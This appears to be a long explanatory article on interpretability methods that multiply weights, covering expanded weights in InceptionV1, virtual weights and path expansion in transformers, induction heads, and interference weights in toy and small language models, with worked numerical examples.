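The algorithm builds curves in stages, from edges to lines and small curves, then to larger curves. Olah and colleagues found that in the last stage, an early curve detector excites a later one of similar orientation through positive weights arranged along the curve. At each point, the later neuron responds to a smaller curve that follows the same path, and early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it there.

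According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial detectors responded much like the originals to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations but were less robust to colours and textures.

The artificial network's success is good evidence for reading weights one layer at a time. It also gives some support to multiplying weights through bottlenecks, because the published curve weights were products of this kind. It is weaker evidence for expanded weights across several full layers, because the network still applied its non-linear steps between stages, and a product without them might not predict the same responses. Different weights might also produce similar responses to the same test images.

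Gorton's 2024 study raised doubts about using neurons as the endpoints of expanded weights. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a larger set. *Curve Detectors* had found gaps in the orientations that curve-detecting neurons covered. Gorton found curve features that filled several of these gaps and others that closely matched known neurons.

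The study also split some neurons into more specific features. The neuron mixed3b 376, a boundary detector with a preference for fur on one side, divided into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Another neuron, conv2d1 44, contributed to several features, including brightness gradients and complex Gabors. An expanded weight that starts or ends at such a neuron combines connections that may serve different purposes.

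In principle, a researcher could extend an expanded weight to a feature instead of a neuron. If the autoencoder gives neuron $j$ a weight of $e_j$ when computing a feature, the expanded weight from neuron $i$ to the feature is $\sum_j E[i,j]\,e_j$. This adds an approximation because it also ignores the later layer's ReLUs. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and studied each layer separately, so didn't test expanded weights to features.

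In a follow-up, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a related method on mixed3b's responses to rotated and reflected copies of the same images. The method sorted features into families that largely matched those circuits researchers had assembled by hand. It also measured the symmetry of individual features. Curve features returned to their original state only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn. Half-turn symmetry could be a useful warning sign for expanded weights, because a feature may get it by combining inputs that face opposite ways.

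Later work questioned whether single neurons or features are the right units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of superposition across layers. If the network spreads a feature over two layers, an expanded weight that ends in one of them measures only part of the connection to that feature.

*Structuring Sparsity* argues that neurons and sparse-autoencoder features give a fractured view of how the network represents curves. Its method groups several directions into a block, and one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through 360°, patterns that repeated once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance in the block's output, those that repeated twice for 18%, and those that repeated three times for 12%. The paper concludes that neurons with half-turn symmetry take input from the pattern that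 repeats twice.

This affects where an expanded weight should start. Suppose the earlier signals vary with orientation $\theta$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which repeat once per turn. Any weighted sum of them also repeats only once per turn, so no expanded weight can turn them into a signal with half-turn symmetry, which repeats twice. ReLUs can, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|$, which has this symmetry. If the starting layer already contains such a signal, later neurons can receive it through their weights without any cancellation.

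## Virtual weights in transformers

Every expanded weight between distant layers of InceptionV1 crosses at least one non-linear step. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also have routes between distant layers that cross almost no non-linear steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used these routes to define another product of weights, the virtual weight.

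### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately. The MLP neurons are much like InceptionV1's but use GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns each vector into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

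A transformer has residual connections around every layer, and the running sum they produce is the residual stream. At any one token, the stream after $n$ layers is

$$x_n = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{n} f_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $f_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ adds. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights. It then does its own computation, multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights, and adds the product to the stream.

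The stream does no processing of its own, so a much later layer can directly read what an early one added.

Suppose neuron A in an early MLP layer writes to a stream of two dimensions with output weights (1, 0.5), and neuron C in a later layer reads with input weights (2, −2). Raising A's activation by 1 changes C's input along the direct route by

$$1 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1.$$

This is the virtual weight from A to C. For whole layers, the virtual weights form the matrix

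$$V = W_I^{2}\,W_O^{1},$$

where $W_O^1$ holds the earlier layer's output weights and $W_I^2$ the later layer's input weights. The later matrix is on the left because Elhage and colleagues write activations as columns. With activations as rows, as in $E = W_1W_2$, the order is reversed but the arithmetic is the same.

The individual dimensions of the stream don't have to mean anything. If we rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees, A's output weights become (−0.5, 1) and C's input weights become (2, 2). These weights describe the same model in different coordinates, and the virtual weight is still −1 + 2 = 1.

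A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues expect such a compressed signal to be unusually hard to interpret, which is a major reason they study virtual weights instead of the stream itself. The circuits researchers skipped InceptionV1's bottlenecks for much the same reason.

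The same limit on rank applies to virtual weights. If two MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, there are about 9.4 million virtual weights between the layers, but their matrix has a rank of at most 768. Unlike the residual stream, a bottleneck in InceptionV1 has a ReLU.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits? (2026)* states that the product defining a virtual weight covers only the part of the residual stream between one component's output and another's input, and that all activation functions are inside the components.

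### Layer normalization

Layer normalization comes between the stream and a layer's input weights. It takes the stream's vector at each token, subtracts the average of its entries, and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their main equations and explain in an appendix how to handle it.

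Everything except the division is the same for every text, so a researcher can fold it into the later layer's input weights. Subtracting the average turns A's output weights from (1, 0.5) into (0.25, −0.25), and the virtual weight from A to C is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It stays the same only because C's input weights sum to zero. If they were (2, 0), the subtraction would lower the virtual weight from 2 to 0.5.

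The divisor depends on the token. If the stream's standard deviation is 4, A's direct contribution to C is a quarter of the virtual weight. The divisor is always positive, so it can't reverse a sign. All neurons in C's layer share the same divisor at a given token, so it also preserves the ranking of their inputs. But each layer has its own divisor, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

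Holding the divisor fixed also means that the virtual weight omits a small effect that the exact gradient includes. When A becomes more active, it changes the standard deviation of the stream, which rescales everything else that C reads.

Elhage and colleagues suggest training transformers with batch normalization instead. It uses fixed averages after training, so a researcher could fold all of it into the weights. Another solution is to train without normalization, as in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where every path is a fixed product of matrices.

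The position of the normalization also matters. *LEMON* (2023) distinguishes three designs. GPT models normalize a copy of the stream as the input to each layer, which is the case described so far. The original BERT, an earlier language model, normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so A's contribution shrinks or grows at every normalization on the way to C. If three normalizations divide it by 2, 1.5 and 1.2, 1/3.6 of it is left. Swin Transformer V2, an image model, uses the third design, which normalizes each layer's output just before adding it to the stream.

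### Routes through other layers

Even with the divisor fixed, a virtual weight is exact only for A's direct effect on C. A may also affect C by changing what the layers in between add to the residual stream.

Suppose neuron M lies between A and C. M reads with weights (0.8, 0.4) and writes with weights (−1, −0.5). Raising A by 1 raises M's input by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If M has a ReLU and is on, it adds (−1, −0.5) to the stream, which cancels the (1, 0.5) that A added.

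| State of M | Direct route | Route through M | Total effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons like M, whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest these neurons may free up space in the residual stream by deleting information, perhaps only under some conditions.

The expanded weight from A to C is the sum over all routes, without M's ReLU, so it is 1 − 1 = 0. In a network with a residual stream, the virtual weight is one term of this sum, the only one that crosses no activation function. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so all the routes in its expanded weights cross activation functions, the kind that virtual weights leave out. The virtual weight equals the gradient from A to C when M is off, and the expanded weight equals it when M is on. If M is on for half of all tokens,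 the average gradient is 0.5, and neither weight is close to that.

The omitted routes multiply quickly. A signal can pass through or skip each layer in between, so ten layers allow 1,024 combinations, of which only one is direct. If the layers were linear, the products would account for all of them. For two linear layers with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, here with activations as columns,

$$(I + W_2)(I + W_1) = I + W_1 + W_2 + W_2W_1,$$

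where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) treats linear residual networks as the standard case in which such an expansion works. A non-linear layer does not split up in this way. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) = 1.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to calling the stream linear because every later layer may respond non-linearly to a vector added to the stream, so the change in the final stream is not simply that vector. The note prefers to call the stream additive, and points out that even a network without residual connections fits the same formula if every layer but the last has a weight of 0 in the sum.

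The objection holds against any claim about A's total effect on C, but it is weaker against the virtual weight, which describes only the direct route. The weights of 0 also matter more than the note allows, because a layer with a weight of 0 has no direct route to later layers. The note's claim that an MLP's output isn't linear in its neurons' activations relies on a formula that ends with a normalization. That formula fits designs like Swin Transformer V2's, but not models that normalize only the input each layer reads.

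### Other residual networks

Elhage and colleagues say that a completely linear residual stream is very unusual among neural networks. They note that even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply non-linear functions either to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. Fleuret's *Residual networks* shows the original ResNet block with a ReLU after the addition. If the stream holds 2 in some dimension and a block adds −3, the ReLU turns the sum, −1, into 0, and later layers can't read anything that earlier neurons contributed in that dimension.

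The product of the weights at the two ends of a ResNet's skip connections is therefore usually an approximation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) had to remove the non-linearity after each skip connection in a ResNet-20 to get a fully linear stream.

Some newer designs also replace the plain sum. In *DeepCrossAttention* (2025), layers read a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs. If the weights are fixed after training, they become an extra factor in the product. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 2 on the two dimensions, the virtual weight from A to C changes from 1 to 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 2 = −1. But the most flexible version calculates the weights from the input, so the virtual weight can differ from text to text.

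### Path expansion

Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea to whole models, using small transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is an attention score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. For each token, the head averages the values of that token and earlier ones, weighted by these fractions, then multiplies the result by its output weights and adds it to the stream.

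Two products of weight matrices summarize an attention head. The product of the query and key weights, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T}W_K$, determines where the head gets its information. The product of the output and value weights, $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$, determines what the head does with it. Both are exact, again leaving normalization aside.

In a one-layer model, with embedding matrix $W_E$ and unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logits are the sum of the direct route and one route through each head $h$:

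$$W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the attention pattern $A^h$ mixes information across tokens, while the matrix in brackets acts on each token separately. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can encode patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

Writing the model as a sum of this kind is called path expansion. Attention patterns normally depend on the text, but if they are fixed, every term is linear in the tokens. A researcher can fix them by recording the patterns in one run of the model and reusing them in a second.

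An attention fraction therefore acts like a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose two heads connect an earlier token to the same logit, with weight products of 3 and −2. If they give that token fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, its total effect is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. If the fractions are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. The sign of the effect depends on the attention fractions as well as the fixed weights, just as it can depend on the rates at which neurons fire in InceptionV1.

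The products still showed that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to specialize in copying, meaning they raised the probability of tokens they attended to. The products also explained a common kind of mistake in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict.

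A second attention layer adds routes through two heads in a row. For heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, the term is

$$\left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right) \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues call a pair of attention heads in different layers a virtual attention head, since the pair has its own attention pattern and its own product of weights. Two layers of 12 heads each contain 144 such pairs, which could matter together even if each has a small effect. The researchers froze the attention patterns in a two-layer model, limited how many heads a route could pass through, and compared the model's prediction errors. Routes through two heads made little difference, although they may matter more in larger models.

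Path expansion stops at MLP layers because GeLU depends on the combined input. MLP layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the expansion covers only part of the model.

### Composition scores and induction heads

Virtual attention heads have a small effect, but an earlier head can also influence a later one by changing its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, depending on whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, keys or values. The first two change the later head's attention pattern, and the third creates a virtual attention head.

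To measure how strongly two heads compose, they multiply the relevant matrices and compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For composition through the keys (K-composition), the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the norm used earlier to rank kernels, here taken over a whole matrix. For queries, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ takes its place, and for values, $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1.

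Unrelated heads rarely score exactly 0, because two random directions in the stream usually overlap a little. In a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared score of two randomly oriented matrices averages $1/d$. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, $d$ is 768 and a typical chance score is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from the scores.

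"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied a two-layer model in which only K-composition stood out, between one head in the first layer and several in the second. The first-layer head mainly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads, called induction heads, continue sequences that have occurred before. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

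K-composition makes this possible. The previous-token head copies information about "Mr" into the residual stream at "Dursley", so the induction head's key at "Dursley" contains that information. When "Mr" occurs again, the induction head's query matches this key.

The score alone can't confirm this explanation because it contains a norm, which discards signs. A high score could equally mean that the later head avoids matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore checked the eigenvalues of the token-to-token matrices, where mostly positive values suggest that tokens match or copy themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive values for both matching and copying. These heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

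The published diagram of the scores was wrong because a software library had multiplied the matrices in the wrong cyclic order, which preserves eigenvalues but not norms. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The remark that most pairs scored well below random matrices accompanied the faulty diagram, so the corrected scores may not support it.

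*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during the training of another two-layer model. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads became induction heads. In the later stages, the induction heads' scores with the other first-layer heads fell, as one would expect if they were specializing in the useful connections.

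A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Suppose one head writes equally strongly in 64 directions, another reads equally strongly from 64, and they share one. The shared direction could carry an important signal, but the score would be 1/64, or about 0.016, less than half the typical chance score in 768 dimensions. *Talking Heads* (2024) found similarly narrow signals between heads that earlier research had identified as interacting. Query and value composition used subspaces of only one or two dimensions, but the study didn't find the same for key composition.

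A score also doesn't show how much a model uses a connection on real text. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) instead uses the three kinds of composition to choose which pathways to ablate, then tests which ones a two-layer model needs for its task.

### Comparison with expanded weights

Both methods multiply weights to connect components that no single stored matrix connects, and both skip an intermediate representation that is hard to interpret. Both also give each connection a single value that is the same for all inputs, but their errors have different sources.

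| | Expanded weight in InceptionV1 | Virtual weight in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Routes included | All routes through the layers in between | The direct route through the residual stream |
| Non-linear steps on those routes | ReLUs, max pooling and, in some copies, normalization | The division in layer normalization |
| Main source of error | Treating every gate as on | Leaving out routes through other layers |

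The distinction is less sharp when path expansion includes routes through attention heads. Between two MLP layers, there is then one weight for the direct route and another for each head in between. Elhage and colleagues compare this set of weights to a convolution kernel, with heads in place of image positions. The two match exactly if each head always attends to a fixed relative position. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token gives the kernel's weight for one token back. Ordinary heads attend to different positions in different texts, so their kernel has no fixed shape.

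Chris Olah wrote the text of *Visualizing Weights* and led the transformer project, which aimed to do for language models something similar to what the circuits project had done for InceptionV1. When Elhage and colleagues define virtual weights, however, they present them as a consequence of the linear residual stream and don't mention the earlier method. They cite *Visualizing Weights* for the more general point that weights become meaningful only in context. They call their products from tokens to tokens "expanded weights", but don't trace the term to the earlier article.

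## Large weight products that have little or no effect

Two neurons or features can have a large product of weights between them but almost no influence on each other in practice, even if the product is exact, as it is for the direct route through a residual stream. Such a product can be a side effect of storing many features in a space with few dimensions. Cancellation can cause the opposite error, where the product is nearly zero even though one neuron strongly affects another.

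### Five features in two dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so if a network gives five features their own directions in that space, some must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition happens.

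Each network compresses a list of feature activations $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then approximates the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$. With two dimensions and five features that were often active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, the network kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

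The product $W^TW$ contains the virtual weight from every feature to every recovered feature. If the five directions have length 1, each entry is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$W^TW \approx \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

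The network only has to copy each feature, so the ideal matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Instead, all 20 connections between different features are non-zero, and half are nearly as large as the useful ones.

A better arrangement could not remove these entries. If $n$ features have directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squares of the unwanted entries add up to at least

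$$\frac{n^2}{m} - n,$$

which is 25/2 − 5 = 7.5 here, exactly the pentagon's total. With many more features than dimensions, the typical size of an unwanted entry is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same as the chance overlap between two random directions.

The unwanted entries do little harm because the network's features are rarely active. If only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, features 3 and 4 receive −0.81 and the ReLU sets them to 0. Features 2 and 5 receive 0.31, which a bias of −0.31 removes. The bias also lowers feature 1 to 0.69, but in trained networks the directions are slightly longer than 1, which compensates for this. The weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 3 has no effect on this input, since feature 3 would be off without it.

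The network can make errors when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have an activation of 1, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU turns both off. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so it turns on even though it was absent from the input. But if each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2.3% of inputs, so the harm from these errors is small compared with the benefit of storing three extra features.

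### Interference weights in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such unwanted connections interference weights. They describe their note as very preliminary, with low confidence throughout.

The first model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are intended, and the rest are interference. A second copy was trained from a different random starting point. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because the task determines which features need connecting, while the random start influences which features overlap.

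The note gives two main definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weight and the weight in an ideal network where features do not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. For example, if the observed weight is 0.9 and the ideal weight is 1, the interference is −0.1 under the first definition, but under the second the whole weight is real if removing it increases the loss.

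Both definitions are hard to apply to large models. Researchers already extract tens of millions of features from such models, and even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. The first definition is also hard to apply because nobody has the ideal network to compare with. It might be possible to reconstruct its weights mathematically if the compressed weights were a sum of the ideal ones, but Olah, Turner and Conerly doubt that they are. For example, if a network stores two features as opposite directions in one dimension and must double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, whereas adding the two ideal weights would give 4.

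An earlier study of a language model found apparent interference weights as large as real ones, so ignoring all small weights may not remove the interference. To reproduce this overlap, the researchers replaced the copying task with a random set of connections. They stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, divided the features into eight blocks, and made about 10% of the possible connections within each block. This gave around 205 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

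The overlap shows that a weight product's size can fail as a test of its effect, but not how often this happens. The researchers had trouble choosing settings that reproduced the patterns they wanted, and these patterns didn't persist when they trained the models to completion.

Interference weights still connect features, even if those connections are useless on ordinary data. The note mentions a hypothesis that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In the pentagon, an adversary could make the network detect feature 2 by activating features 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that interference weights matter less than other weights for judging a model's safety, but they aren't fully convinced and want the claim seriously scrutinized.

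### Features that are never active together

To look for interference in real language models, researchers need interpretable units, and many MLP neurons are polysemantic. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the layer's neurons, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive on any one token. Each feature has encoder weights, which read from the residual stream, and decoder weights, which write to it.

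A transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, reproduces the MLP layer's computation, so a researcher can follow a signal across the layer without differentiating through its neurons. The virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder weights and the later feature's encoder weights.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this idea using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and can write to the outputs of all the MLP layers from there on. For an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, the virtual weight adds up every decoder that writes before $t$ reads:

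$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t.$$

Here, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

They then sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Many virtual weights connected features that were never active on the same token. So did a significant proportion of the most extreme positive weights, those larger than 99.9999% of the others.

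If two features never fire together in a sample of text, a positive weight between them probably has little effect, though the sample might have missed rare texts in which it matters. The evidence is weaker for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be what prevents the later feature from firing alongside the earlier one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledges that the group had suggested, without further evidence, that unused weights were interference.

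The researchers used two formulas to give less importance to unused connections. The first, expected residual attribution (ERA), had already appeared in work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues. If $a_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $a_j$ that of the later one,

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 if the later feature is active and 0 if not. ERA is the average contribution of the earlier feature while the later one is active. It is 0 if the two are never active together, however large their virtual weight.

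ERA counts a barely active later feature as much as a strongly active one. This is a problem because weak activations are often polysemantic. The second formula, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more importance to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 on 10 out of 100 tokens and is off on the rest. It has virtual weights to three later features, X, Y and Z:

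| Later feature | Virtual weight | Active tokens shared with A | Active tokens without A | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | None | 10, at activation 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 5, at activation 4 | 5, at activation 1 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Z | 1 | 8, at activation 0.1 | 40, at activation 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The virtual weights alone rank X first. ERA removes X but ranks Z above Y, although Z is barely active when A is active. TWERA ranks Y far above Z.

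Both formulas also correct for the arbitrary scale of the earlier feature's activations.

Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. However, some extremely small virtual weights received high TWERA values, so the ranking depended heavily on which features were active together and less on the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If A always switches a later feature off, the two are never active together, and both formulas give the connection a value of 0 even though A determines whether that feature fires.

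### Interference in a trained language model

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson tested the loss-based definition on a real language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalization or biases on English text and code. It has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, so the model's outputs stayed the same.

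The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 possible positions. Each input therefore consists of one token and one position, out of 5,120 possibilities in total. Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights, whose sizes follow from these numbers:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to transcoder feature, directly | 21.0 million |
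| Transcoder feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to transcoder feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for the attention scores of four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million stored parameters.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. Given the text up to the token "IN", the model must predict the final "E". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight raises the score of "utions", but this token never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is large only because the two tokens' directions in the residual stream happen to align.

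Neither attention nor the MLP layer scores "E" highest either. Attention most strongly promotes "ely", and the MLP layer promotes "ATION". The model gets the right answer because all its routes give "E" a fairly high score, while the wrong tokens they score highest differ.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which weights matter, Turner, Wu and Batson measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

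$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of these contributions under the model's predicted probabilities $p$. Variance is appropriate because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss.

For a weight $w$ that leads directly to logit $j$, the formula simplifies to

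$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation at the start of the connection, or 1 for a token that is present. Suppose a token makes up 1% of a text. A weight of 4 from it to a word with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.00125, over 150 times as much. The larger weight has almost no effect because quadrupling or even multiplying by 50 a tiny probability still leaves it tiny.

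For each weight that leads to a transcoder feature, the researchers compared the feature's activation with and without the weight. Unlike ERA and TWERA, this comparison accounts for inhibition that keeps a feature off.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it. For a weight to logit $j$, removal changes the loss at one position by

$$\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j=t),$$

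where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. Suppose $sw$ is 2 and the model gives token $j$ a probability of 0.2. If $j$ is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.19. If $j$ is right, removing it raises the loss by 1.81. The weight is therefore helpful overall if $j$ is right more than about 9.5% of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can never help on the training data, because there "utions" is wrong every time.

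Its effectiveness is also about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When ranked by effectiveness, the top weights from "IN" lead to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. Effectiveness values are also much more spread out than virtual weights. For "IN", a typical virtual weight is about a third as large as the largest, while a typical effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the highest.

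Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of words in the Latin alphabet. The large positive weights are very helpful, and ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of by size barely changes which ones come first.

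Ranking weights by effectiveness does not always remove interference, either. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. The ranking moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

A third feature, which is strongly active only on newlines in code, shows another way for large weights to have little effect. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions, but positions also affect it through attention. This second contribution almost exactly offsets the direct one, so their sum is roughly constant. The direct weights alone make the feature appear to track position in the text because they leave out the effect through attention. The most effective weights are the negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which prevent the feature from firing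 on anything but a newline.

### How many weights the model needs

The researchers removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that assigns equal probability to all 4,096 tokens.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

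Removing 85% of the weights therefore reduces the model's improvement over guessing by only about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse at every stage, which is strong evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in this model.

Still, the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of all the expanded weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model perform much worse.

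To see whether a better measure could remove more weights, they estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful and 12.7% had no effect, leaving roughly 40% harmful. Each weight's average effect is hard to measure because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, but tens of percent of the weights were helpful by a statistically significant amount.

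The helpful weights were only slightly more common than the harmful ones but had much larger effects. In the sample, their total benefit was about 13 times the total harm. Results were similar in a separate sample that included more of the most effective weights. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

The benefit was also concentrated in a small share of the weights. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights would account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and the effect of removing many together could differ from that sum.

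Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that removing interference probably won't be enough to make the model simple. They suspect the model needs so many weights partly because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, if the model handles all nouns alike, one connection from "noun" could replace thousands of connections from individual tokens.

Their evidence for interference is much more direct than a lack of shared activity, but it comes from one small model whose loss was still falling when training ended. Their methods would also take too much compute to use on most connections in a large model.

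### Whether InceptionV1 has interference weights

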